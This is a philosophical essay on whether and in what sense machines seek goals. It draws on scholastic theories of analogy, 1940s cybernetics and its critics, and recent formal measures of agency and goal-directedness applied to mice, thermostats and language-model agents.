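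Li Vecchi (2010), in *Analogical Deduction via a Calculus of Predicables*, reaches a similar result using an argument about Tiresias, the blind prophet of Greek legend. If Tiresias is clear-sighted, he has true beliefs; he is clear-sighted; so he has true beliefs. The argument is invalid if "clear-sighted" refers to the eyes in one premise and to the understanding in the other. Li Vecchi repairs it by putting both senses under a common genus, having accurate perception, of which seeing and understanding are two kinds. Cajetan rejected any such genus because he wanted to use analogy to speak about God, who belongs to no genus, but that reason doesn't apply to thermostats. Li Vecchi agrees with Cajetan that the inference depends on the shared proportion, but thinks it is the genus that entitles us to use one word for both senses.

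### One sense for people and machines

John Duns Scotus gave the classic case for a single concept of being. In his early works on logic, he held that "being" was equivocal by chance, like "dog" used of an animal and a constellation. He later decided that metaphysics and theology were impossible without one concept of being. His best-known argument is that we can be certain that something is a being while doubting whether it is a substance (such as a horse) or an accident (such as the horse's colour), so we must have a concept of being that leaves open which of the two it is.

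The argument transfers easily to goals. Suppose a woman driving home notices a car behind her. It turns when she turns, slows when she slows, and is still there after she goes twice round a roundabout. She becomes certain that the car is following her before she knows whether a person or a computer is driving it. So she seems to have a concept of following that is neutral between the two.

Some of Aquinas's followers thought that an analogical word could express an ordered cluster of concepts, perhaps joined by "or". On that view, the woman is certain only that either a person is following her or somebody's program is carrying out an order to do so. We can be certain that a word applies without knowing in which sense, even when nobody thinks the word has a single sense. If a reliable friend says that there is something healthy in a sealed box, I can be sure of it without knowing whether the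 box holds a rabbit or a carrot. That doesn't show that rabbits and carrots share one kind of health.

The two cases differ, though, because my belief about the box comes from my friend's use of a certain word, while the woman has watched the car. Whoever is driving, what she saw is good evidence that the car adjusts its path to stay behind hers. Scotus's argument therefore gives some support to a common core, but it doesn't show that this core is all that "following" means when a person does it.

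Someone can accept the common core without thinking that people are like thermostats in other respects. Medieval logicians agreed that "animal" applies to human beings and donkeys in a single sense, although they thought human beings far more perfect. Similarly, the woman on the railway platform may know what she is doing, have reasons for it and care about missing her train, and still seek her goal in the same sense as a thermostat does.

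### A hammer, a clock and two thermostats

The four conditions are easier to judge when applied to particular devices. The first is a hammer, whose goal, if it has one, is that the nail should be in the wood. The second is an ordinary pendulum clock, whose goal is to show the right time. The last two are thermostats from the same factory, both set to 20 °C. One works, but an electrician has connected the other the wrong way round, so that the heater comes on when the room reaches 22 °C and goes off when it falls to 18 °C. The room therefore moves away from 20 °C. If it starts cool with the heater off, it gets colder until it is about as cold as it is outside. If the sun warms it to 22 °C, the heater comes on and makes it hotter until heat escapes as fast as the heater supplies it.

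| Is it true that M seeks G? | Attribution | Proportionality | Common core | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer: the nail is in the wood | Yes | No, it has no error signal | No, it does nothing different when the nail bends | Hardly ever a useful likeness |
| Clock: the hands show the right time | Yes | No, it has nothing to compare its hands with | No, hands that are ten minutes slow stay slow | Sometimes useful |
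| Working thermostat: the room is at 20 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Useful |
| Thermostat wired backwards: the room is at 20 °C | Yes | No, the signal makes the gap wider | No, the room moves away from 20 °C | Misleading, since it acts as if it disliked 20 °C |

The answers for the clock depend on which goal is being considered as well as on the device. A pendulum clock returns to its usual swing after a slight knock, so there is a modest case for saying that it seeks a steady beat, but none for saying that it seeks the right time. A clock that checks itself against a radio signal would get "yes" in the first three columns.

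Every entry in the attribution column is "yes". A carpenter wants the nail in the wood and somebody made the hammer for driving nails, so the hammer satisfies the condition. Yet nobody thinks that a hammer is trying to do anything. The analogy with "medical" has the same limitation, since a scalpel is as medical as any hospital machine and still seeks nothing. Attribution explains how a machine's goal can depend on a person's, but it can't explain why people describe a thermostat, but not a hammer, as seeking a goal.

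The common core explains that difference straight away, but it has trouble with the wrongly connected thermostat. It correctly implies that this device does not seek 20 °C. But a brick on the sitting-room wall does not seek 20 °C either, and only the thermostat has gone wrong. The common core can't account for this, because the condition only describes what a device does, and a device that doesn't meet it is simply a device of another sort.

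Nor would a closer look at the mechanism help. Imagine that a physics teacher buys the same model and deliberately connects it in the same wrong way, to show a class how a small change can run out of control. The two devices are now alike down to the last screw and behave alike in every room. The teacher's is working perfectly and the electrician's is faulty, and what makes the difference is what somebody meant each of them to do. (Theories of function that try to account for malfunction without mentioning anyone's intentions have to find this difference elsewhere.)

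People can go wrong in this way too. A hotel guest who wants a hot shower turns the tap the wrong way and makes the water colder. For a few seconds she is like the badly connected thermostat, because she responds to the gap between the temperature she wants and the one she has by widening it. But she is certainly seeking hot water. Her action is a mistake because of her own intention, whereas the thermostat's is a mistake because of someone else's. So the common core can't be all that "seeks" means when we say it of a person, even if it is part of the meaning.

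### Combining the two

Attribution and the common core each supply what the other lacks, so an obvious solution is to require both. On this account, M seeks G when someone intends G and made M as the means to it, and M's behaviour varies so that G results despite disturbance. The working thermostat therefore seeks its goal, but the hammer and the thermostat wired backwards do not.

Put like this, though, the account still doesn't explain failure. The wrongly connected thermostat meets the condition about intention but not the one about behaviour. The same is true of the hammer, yet the hammer has not failed, because nobody meant it to correct itself. The intention has to cover how the device works as well as the result. A better version is that M seeks G when someone made M to bring about G by correcting itself, and M does so. The thermostat is faulty because it meets the first half of this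 definition but not the second. The hammer and the pendulum clock don't meet the first half, so neither has failed at seeking a goal.

The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) had a version of attribution that suits this account better than Cajetan's. He distinguished extrinsic attribution, in which only the primary thing really has the property, as only the animal has health, from intrinsic attribution, in which both things have it but one depends on the other for it. His main example of the intrinsic kind was being. Creatures really do exist themselves, but their existence depends on God's. Similarly, on a mixed account, the thermostat really does correct itself, but it depends on a maker for that ability.

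The fit isn't perfect, because Suárez thought that a creature could not exist at all without depending on God, whereas a thermostat can go on correcting the temperature long after its makers are dead. A device with the same parts that came together by accident would correct it just as well. The thermostat's self-correction therefore depends on its makers only in that they built it. But not correcting the temperature counts as a failure only in a device that has a maker.

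Cajetan would have objected to calling this attribution, and for a long time Thomists took his account of analogy to be Aquinas's own. Modern scholars disagree about whether it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas relied on proportionality to explain the words we use of God in *De Veritate*, a fairly early work, but returned to attribution in his two *Summas*, now tying it to the idea that effects resemble their causes. Bernard Montagnes and John Wippel conclude that Cajetan departed from Aquinas's mature view. Ralph McInerny argues that Cajetan misread even the early commentary on which he based his division. Lawrence Dewan replies that McInerny left out words in that commentary which support Cajetan. Hochschild thinks that Aquinas never changed his mind and merely chose whichever classification suited the question. Murray blames the commentators, especially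 Cajetan, for giving a rigid structure to something that Aquinas used flexibly.

The dispute over how to read Aquinas matters less for machines than one might expect, because neither reading supports citing him for the view that a machine gets its goals from its maker without resembling the maker in any way. If Montagnes is right, the mature Aquinas combined dependence on a cause with likeness to it, which Cajetan kept apart. Hochschild defends Cajetan, but he too combines them, since he argues that attribution based on cause and effect always presupposes a proportional likeness. Aquinas's general principle that every agent produces something like itself sounds doubtful when applied to tools, because a hammer is not much like a blacksmith. A thermostat is a little like the servant who used to tend the fire, but only because somebody designed it to take over the servant's job.

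The mixed account also has drawbacks. The human body keeps itself near 37 °C by much the same kind of correction as a thermostat, yet nobody designed it to, unless Aquinas is right that God did. Anyone who rejects his view has to either deny that the body is trying to stay at 37 °C or say that it is trying in a different sense from the thermostat. Both options are awkward because the body and the thermostat work so similarly.

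The account also makes seeking depend on history, so one of two identical devices may seek a goal while the other does not. This is perhaps easier to accept, since we have no trouble understanding that a forged banknote is not money even if it is a perfect copy.

A harder case is a thermostat whose sensor sits in a sunny corner. The device holds that corner at 20 °C while the rest of the room stays at 15. The family wants the whole room at 20, which the device does not achieve, and nobody wanted only the corner kept at 20. No goal satisfies both halves of the condition, so the device seeks no goal, even though it is clearly regulating the corner's temperature.

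An alternative is to separate the two halves and use a different verb for each. "Seeks" would then mean only the common core, and "is for" would carry the maker's intention. The body seeks 37 °C and the badly placed thermostat seeks 20 °C in its corner, but the thermostat is for warming the room. The faulty thermostat is for seeking 20 °C but doesn't seek it. This account is tidier, and the verdicts about hammers and clocks stay the same. But the guest in the shower is a problem for this account, because she seeks hot water while doing the opposite of what the common core requires, so "seeks" can't mean only the core when we use it of her. The choice between the mixed account and the tidier one matters when a system corrects itself towards something that no designer intended, but it makes almost no difference for a thermostat that somebody has designed, placed and connected properly.

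### Makers, machines and the measure of the human

Andrew Davison, Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, has applied the same traditions to machine learning, the technique of building programs by training them on data. In Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, he explains that he asks how theology might help people understand and describe the technology, rather than studying its effects on society. In *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy* (2021), he argues that it would be unwise either to equate the capacities of these systems with human ones or to treat the two as wholly unconnected. He finds a middle way in Aquinas, Cajetan and Suárez. Davison remarks that theologians already have to explain how a word such as "wise" can apply both to creatures and to their creator, and he calls the case of people and their computers "more mundane" by comparison.

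Davison sets out a range of theories without settling on one. At one end are accounts that stress a speaker's ingenuity in extending a word beyond its usual use, and these are close to the metaphor condition. At the other end, the analogy rests on a real connection between the human being and the computer. That connection may be direct, because a human being made the computer, or it may go through something more ultimate to which both are related, which leads Davison to ask whether all such capacities come from God.

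Aquinas draws a similar distinction in a passage of the *Summa Contra Gentiles* translated in *Of God and His Creatures*. Several things may share a name because each is related to some further thing, as food and medicine are both related to health, or two things may share a name because one is related to the other. The scalpel and the midwife are an example of the first kind, since both are related to the art of medicine. On the attribution view, "seeks", said of an owner and a thermostat, is an example of the second kind, because the thermostat's seeking is related to the owner's and the owner's is not related to anything further. Bringing in God makes it an example of the first kind, since the person and the machine are then both related to a third thing. The resulting theory explains how a body can have goals without a human designer, but only to someone who already believes in a divine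 designer.

Davison favours "medical" more firmly in a later article, *Tools are for the worker* (Davison 2024), which proposes that we think of machine learning as an instrument in the scholastic sense. An instrument, by definition, acts only because an agent moves it to act. Davison grants that instruments let people do things they otherwise could not, but he treats the makers and users as primary. The definition fits a scalpel exactly. It fits a thermostat less well, because the thermostat can switch the heater on at three in the morning, when nobody is acting on it. One can say that whoever turned the dial hours earlier moved it to act, much as Aquinas's archer still accounts for the arrow after it has left the bow. But "moves" explains less as the delay grows and as the device responds to more things its user never knew about.

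Murray made a similar claim about intelligence twenty years ago. He held that human intelligence is the primary case, that artificial intelligence is named after it, and that the purpose of the code is a matter of human intent. He added that machines which copied themselves would still carry something of the intelligence that first conceived them. That seems right about where the machines came from, but it may not settle what they are aiming at, since children too owe their existence and much of their upbringing to other people's plans.

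In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of an Inverted Analogy*, the philosopher Juan David Quiceno Osorio (2025) worries that people are starting to reverse the analogy between human and machine intelligence. He maintains that intelligence is human in the primary sense and artificial only in a derived one. People invert the analogy when they start from a mechanical picture of the brain, conclude that a computer is a much improved version of the same thing, and then judge human beings by how well they measure up to it. He compares this to Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection and died of it. As a remedy, he wants to restore the human being as *princeps analogatum*, the primary thing to which other uses of "intelligence" refer. He also suggests that plainer terms might help in some fields, such as "data compilation" instead of "learning".

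His case for this order rests largely on defining intelligence as something only a person can have, which means it can't be artificial. Someone who suspects that people and machines have a common core will not accept that definition. He also wavers about how alike people and machines are. He writes that words such as "learning" now refer to mechanisms that do not resemble what the words originally meant, but a paragraph later he allows an "ontological kinship" between human beings and what they make. Only the claim of kinship fits his own talk of analogy.

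The warning about intelligence is also useful for goals. It would be an inversion to take the thermostat as the clear example of goal-seeking and reduce the human case to match, so that wanting a warm room is nothing but a gap and a correction. On that view, the hotel guest is not seeking hot water until she turns the tap the other way. Believing that goal-seeking has a common core is not in itself an inversion, because a word with a single sense has no primary case, just as "animal" applies equally to the ox and the donkey.

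## Does self-correction give a machine a purpose of its own?

The best-known defence of the idea that "seeks" might have one sense for people and machines is a short essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, which appeared in the middle of the Second World War and became central to the founding of cybernetics. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

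In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to show that purpose is a respectable scientific idea. They classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs alone, deliberately ignoring what the object is made of. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. This definition includes changes in inanimate things such as puddles, so they narrowed it through a series of divisions.

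### The torpedo and the clock

The first division is between active behaviour, for which the object itself supplies the energy, and passive behaviour, for which the energy comes directly from outside or stays outside. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which uses energy that remains in the air around it. Taken strictly, this makes a wall thermostat passive too, because the energy it controls is the boiler's. The classification can go further only if the thermostat, the boiler and its tank of oil are counted as a single object.

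"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise purposeless. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defends the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects that purpose and the movements follow automatically, without the person commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. The paper calls this a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. According to the paper, it explains why experimenters who stimulated the motor regions of the brain had not reproduced voluntary action, since they had triggered movements without triggering a purpose.

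"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. Roulette wheels are designed to be purposeless. A clock is designed with a purpose, but its movement doesn't strive towards a final condition; the hands reach twelve and carry on. A soldier may use a gun for a definite purpose, but the gun can also be fired at random, so attaining a goal is no part of how it performs. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because it changes course according to the target's position. The paper calls such machines intrinsically purposeful.

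All these machines have designers who intended something, and the classification takes no account of it. This is where the three authors part company with anyone who thinks that machines get their goals by attribution. (The clock ends up in a class that their diagram labels "random", which is an odd thing to call a clock.)

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Feedback here means negative feedback, which corrects errors, as in a thermostat. In positive feedback, found in some amplifiers, the returning output adds to the input and corrects nothing. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but has no feedback, because it is too fast for signals from the snake's eyes to adjust it once it has begun. The paper uses "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour guided by feedback.

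Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow and arrow takes a still higher order. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders they can manage.

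Their best evidence for treating machines and organisms alike is a fault that both can have. A machine that homes in on a moving light may overshoot, get a stronger signal the other way, overshoot further, and swing more and more widely until it misses. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. They suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. If people and machines fail in the same way, and perhaps for the same reason, they probably also work in a similar way when they succeed. This supports treating them alike only in how they control movement, because the patient wants the water just as much whether or not the hand shakes.

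"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes some purposeful behaviour as non-feedback, but it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are necessary at some time. The snake arguably meets this requirement, since it sees the frog before it strikes. The paper's other example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine that cannot detect light but that somebody sets to run into a bright object. Only the person who aimed the machine got a signal from the goal. This makes it the same case as Aquinas's arrow, and it is hard to see why the machine should count as purposeful if a gun doesn't.

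### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked almost every term in the essay. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that under the essay's definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal has a similar weakness. A clockwork car that runs across the floor and stops against the skirting board supplies its own energy and ends up in a definite spatial relation to another object. The definition therefore allows someone to interpret the skirting board as the car's goal.

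Requiring feedback would exclude the car, because nothing corrects its course. But Taylor suggested a simpler way to describe negative feedback, in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. A gas flame fits that description if it makes a pan of milk boil over and the milk puts it out, yet nobody thinks the flame was trying to go out. The original wording, which refers to a margin of error relative to a goal, excludes the flame only for someone who already knows what the flame's goal is or that it has none. Taylor doubted that people can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

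Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also complained that he had not given his own idea of purpose, which they thought weakened his criticisms. Taylor accepted that he had not given one, but denied that this weakened his criticisms, and then gave his definition. For him, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

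Taylor also pointed out that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to discover their goals. This is awkward for Rosenblueth and Wiener, because the 1943 essay based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity, which an observer cannot infer from inputs and outputs. Neither position was new. Taylor noted that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a thesis virtually identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally held that an action has a purpose when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it, a view closer to Taylor's.

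Another critic, the philosopher Hans Jonas, charged the cyberneticists with confusing serving a purpose, as the torpedo serves the navy's, with having one. In Jonas's view, living things have purposes because they have needs and must keep taking in food to survive, while a torpedo loses nothing if it misses.

Suppose a torpedo circles back and sinks the submarine that fired it. Its self-correction was a complete success, but it failed the navy. The goal its behaviour is directed towards (reaching a ship) is therefore different from the purpose it serves (sinking the enemy's ships). The purpose is clearly the navy's, while the goal depends on how the torpedo works, and Jonas's distinction still allows us to call it the torpedo's goal in a thin sense. But the phrase "intrinsically purposeful" suggests more than this. The fact that the correction happens inside the torpedo is no reason to think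 that anything matters to it.

### More design than the designer put in

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine which can use information from its own experience may eventually show more design than its designer gave it. If a machine could do only what its designer had put into it, there would be little point in asking whether it had a purpose of its own. Ashby made the argument in a 1952 article on whether a mechanical chess-player can outplay its designer, which is summarised in the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that collects several of his papers. He held that the true designer of such a machine is the human being together with the surroundings that sent the information. The introduction adds that a famous argument for the existence of God assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer gave it.

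A later paper in the chapter, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, explains how this is possible. Ashby imagines a medieval engineer who insists that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than the man puts in. He answers with the example of a stoker, who can keep a whole factory turning with a shovel because his own small power releases the much larger power in the coal. Ashby thinks selection works in the same way. When he needs a plumber and chooses Green over Brown, the only other one he knows, he makes a selection of one from two, or one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a much larger selection of 15.6 bits (2^15.6 ≈ 50,000).

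Ashby's homeostat puts this into practice. It consists of four boxes of components that affect one another through feedback, and its task is to keep four needles stable at their central positions. A bystander may set the connections between the boxes in any way. If the needles do not settle at the centre, the machine keeps changing the conditions inside the boxes, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they do. Ashby supplied the random numbers but did not foresee which combinations would work.

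This is a good answer to the critic who thinks that a machine can do no more than its designer can. The designer need not know the solution or be able to find it. By the time the chapter's editor was at work, a program had beaten the world backgammon champion. But the argument is about how well a machine can reach a goal, and we can learn very little from it about whose goal it is. Ashby decided that the needles should rest at the centre. In the machine he imagines for solving social problems, people first select what they want, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and the machine then looks for a way of organising society that achieves it. Similarly, his secretary does far more selecting than he does, but the goal of getting the leak fixed is his.

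Information from the surroundings could in principle change a machine's target as well as its methods. The homeostat has no means of using such information to change its target, so it provides no evidence either way.

### The target that isn't there

Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal by its relation to another object or event and write that signals from the goal have to direct the behaviour. But a man who spends an afternoon looking for a pair of scissors that his wife threw away last week clearly has a purpose, even though the scissors can't send him any signals. The same problem arises for a torpedo that somebody fires into an empty sea.

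Their other formulation, which uses the difference between the present state and a final state, avoids this problem because the final state need not exist yet or ever. It only has to affect what happens inside the searcher. *Difference-Engines*, another page of Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, observes that a goal-driven system seems to be concerned with "something else that doesn't yet exist". His difference-engines can do this because they contain a description of the situation they are to bring about. The man has a description of scissors in his head, and the torpedo has some physical arrangement that determines what counts as a target.

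The solution makes it harder to find purpose in behaviour without looking at structure, as the 1943 essay was supposed to do. Someone watching a torpedo circle in an empty sea cannot tell whether it is searching or has a jammed rudder. They have to open it up, or put a ship in front of it and see what happens.

The opposite problem is that a machine's behaviour can fit too many goals. Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of propellers and hits a freighter. Its goal could have been to reach the loudest noise, the propeller or the ship, or to sink the ship. An experiment can rule out some of these. If the freighter tows a loudspeaker and the torpedo heads for that instead, the goal was not the ship.

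It is much harder to tell whether the torpedo's goal is to touch the hull or to sink the ship. Testing it on an unsinkable ship would not settle the question. The torpedo might attack all the same, but so would a captain who wanted to sink the ship and did not know that he couldn't. To tell whether something wants to sink a ship or merely to hit it, we have to know what it believes about hitting ships, and the torpedo's behaviour gives us no reason to think it has any such belief. As Taylor suspected, people say it was trying to sink the freighter because they know what navies want.

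### A mouse on ice

A more recent definition is based on changing the situation and watching what happens. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

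Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can choose to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it may go right and find the cheese there, or slip left and happen to find it there. Its chance of getting the cheese is therefore

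0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse goes left, its chance of finding cheese is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse seeking cheese goes right.

An observer can't tell a mouse that is after cheese from one that always turns right out of habit while the cheese is usually on the right. Suppose the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. The two totals change places, and the mouse that is after cheese will learn to go left. It will also learn to go left if the probability stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. The mouse with the habit will keep turning right in both cases.

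Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. The graph includes the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, along with the rule behind each: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese is. If experiments show that changing the other two rules changes the decision rule, the researchers add arrows from those two rules to the decision rule. From these arrows they can identify the agent and its goal without assuming either at the start.

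The definition deals with the missing object quite well. The cheese is missing from the right-hand square one time in ten, but the mouse's choice of right is still goal-directed, because what matters is what it would do if the odds were different. The definition also separates wanting cheese from wanting to be on the right. However, the mouse adapts only if it is aware of the change, and awareness sounds like the belief that Taylor said was missing. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could become aware by learning from repeated trials, which requires no richer belief than a mouse might have. The man hunting for his scissors has to be aware in a stronger sense, because he would stop at once if his wife told him what she had done.

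A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in much the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it is frozen after training and would not adapt. They call it an important insight that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

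This gives a precise meaning to saying that a machine's goal depends on its maker, but hammers are a problem for it, as they were for attribution. A toolmaker who heard that nails would be twice as large would make a bigger hammer, so a hammer together with its creation process is also an agent. And if the agent is the designer and the thermostat together, it doesn't follow that the thermostat itself has the goal.

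The homeostat seems to pass the test without Ashby's help. If somebody changes the connections so that its parts affect each other differently, it tries new settings until the needles return to the centre. So a machine can be an agent in this sense by itself even when somebody else chose its target. Some newer systems may also pass, since a language model told in its instructions that "left" and "right" have been swapped may adjust without retraining.

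### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and everything else, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures goal-directedness by degrees. It starts from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Its score is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

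In their simplest example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Each prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones score below 0.

1. A random guesser gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores an average of −0.69.
2. A better predictor supposes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and picks the error rate that fits best. Here that means predicting "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8. The average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
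3. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options.

A low score may mean that the mouse doesn't much care about cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. An agent that uses them fully scores 1, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. In one of its examples, an agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best tower from them, however hard it tries. The mouse can be scored in the same way. If it gets 1 point for finding the cheese and −1 for missing it, going the right way 80 per cent of the time earns 0.6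 points on average. If it could have found the cheese every time, its score is 0.6. If its sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time, it is doing as well as it can and scores 1.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Prediction score | Use of capabilities, if it could always find the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.6 |
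| Never | 0.69 | −1 |

The bottom two rows show a peculiarity of the prediction score. A mouse that always runs away from cheese is just as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and so gets the same score. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one can put a minus sign in front where a system does worse than chance.)

They also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and worked out the best behaviour each time. As the goal became easier, the score for that goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. But when they had a program search for whichever goal fitted the behaviour best, the score stayed high. The best behaviour is to head for the nearest rewarded squares, so it looks directed only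 at those squares, even though all the goal squares were rewarded equally. So even when a machine does exactly what its designers specified, the goal that best predicts its behaviour may be narrower than the one they had in mind.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. The torpedo will therefore seem at least as directed at touching the hull as at sinking the ship, whatever the navy intended.

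When the goal's object is missing, the score is always zero, because the measure gives no credit for a goal that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate this problem with a mouse in a maze that has no cheese. Every route is equally good, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering. They also ask how specifically we should describe the mouse's goal. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

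MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as a measure of evidence, so the empty maze is not much of a problem for it. They accept that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, and one can put cheese in the maze. How finely to describe a goal is a harder question, because no number of experiments will exhaust the possible descriptions. But people's goals are unclear in this way too. A woman can want cheese without knowing whether she would settle for cream cheese.

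Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on choices the observer makes. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the maximum score if its directedness is measured towards its own actions. Somebody has to choose which outcomes to measure, and they will usually choose ones that matter to people. This dependence on the observer is a milder version of Taylor's complaint, and no formula removes it. The scores aren't arbitrary, though, because once the outcomes are fixed, a mouse that goes for the cheese scores higher than one that acts at random.

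MacDermott and colleagues thought that looking inside a system might eventually do better than watching its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does both. The researchers had a language model navigate a grid to a goal, and compared its moves with the best possible ones as they varied the grid's size and number of obstacles. The model's performance depended on the task's difficulty, and held up when they changed the grid without changing the difficulty. They then used probes, programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

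The model therefore appears to contain something like Minsky's description of a desired situation, which would help with the empty maze, where we can learn nothing from behaviour alone. But this doesn't show that the map guides the model's behaviour, since a probe can find information that a system never uses. The goal is on the map because the researchers gave the model that task, much as the dial is at 20 °C because somebody set it there.

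## Whose purpose is it when a machine does what its designer did not intend?

In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, a machine that removed unwanted hair by exposing the client's face to X-rays for four minutes, often once a week for several months. The hair came out as Geyser intended, but the X-rays also caused skin disease and cancer, and the American authorities banned the machine in the 1940s. Vaesen (2011) uses the case in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* to show that people expect an artefact to perform its function and to avoid doing certain things.

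The Tricho System caused cancer, and nobody would say that this was its purpose or that it was trying to do so. Much of what machines do against their designers' wishes is likewise a side effect or a breakdown. But some machines do an unintended thing so skilfully and consistently that it looks like a purpose. We need to know what determines an artefact's purpose before we can tell whether such a machine has failed at its purpose or acquired a different one.

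### What a screwdriver is for

The simplest theory is that the designer's intention determines a machine's purpose. A screwdriver is for turning screws because somebody designed it to turn them. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker supports a version of this theory by arguing that to call an artefact faulty is to refer to what its designers or users intended.

Dennett argues that designers' intentions do not settle what an artefact is for. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports two of his examples: an old-fashioned iron bought as a doorstop and a mainframe computer used as a boat anchor. We can tell that the computer is serving as an anchor without consulting its engineers. A defender of the designer can reply that the iron is still for ironing, whatever its owner does with it.

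Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, Dutch philosophers of technology, explain an artefact's function in terms of plans for using it. A use plan is a series of actions, some involving the artefact, that leads to a goal. For a screwdriver, it includes choosing the right size, fitting the tip into the slot and turning. On their theory, people can properly ascribe the function of turning screws to the screwdriver if they believe, with good grounds, that the plan works partly because the tool can turn screws. Whoever devised the plan must also have chosen the tool for that ability and passed the plan on.

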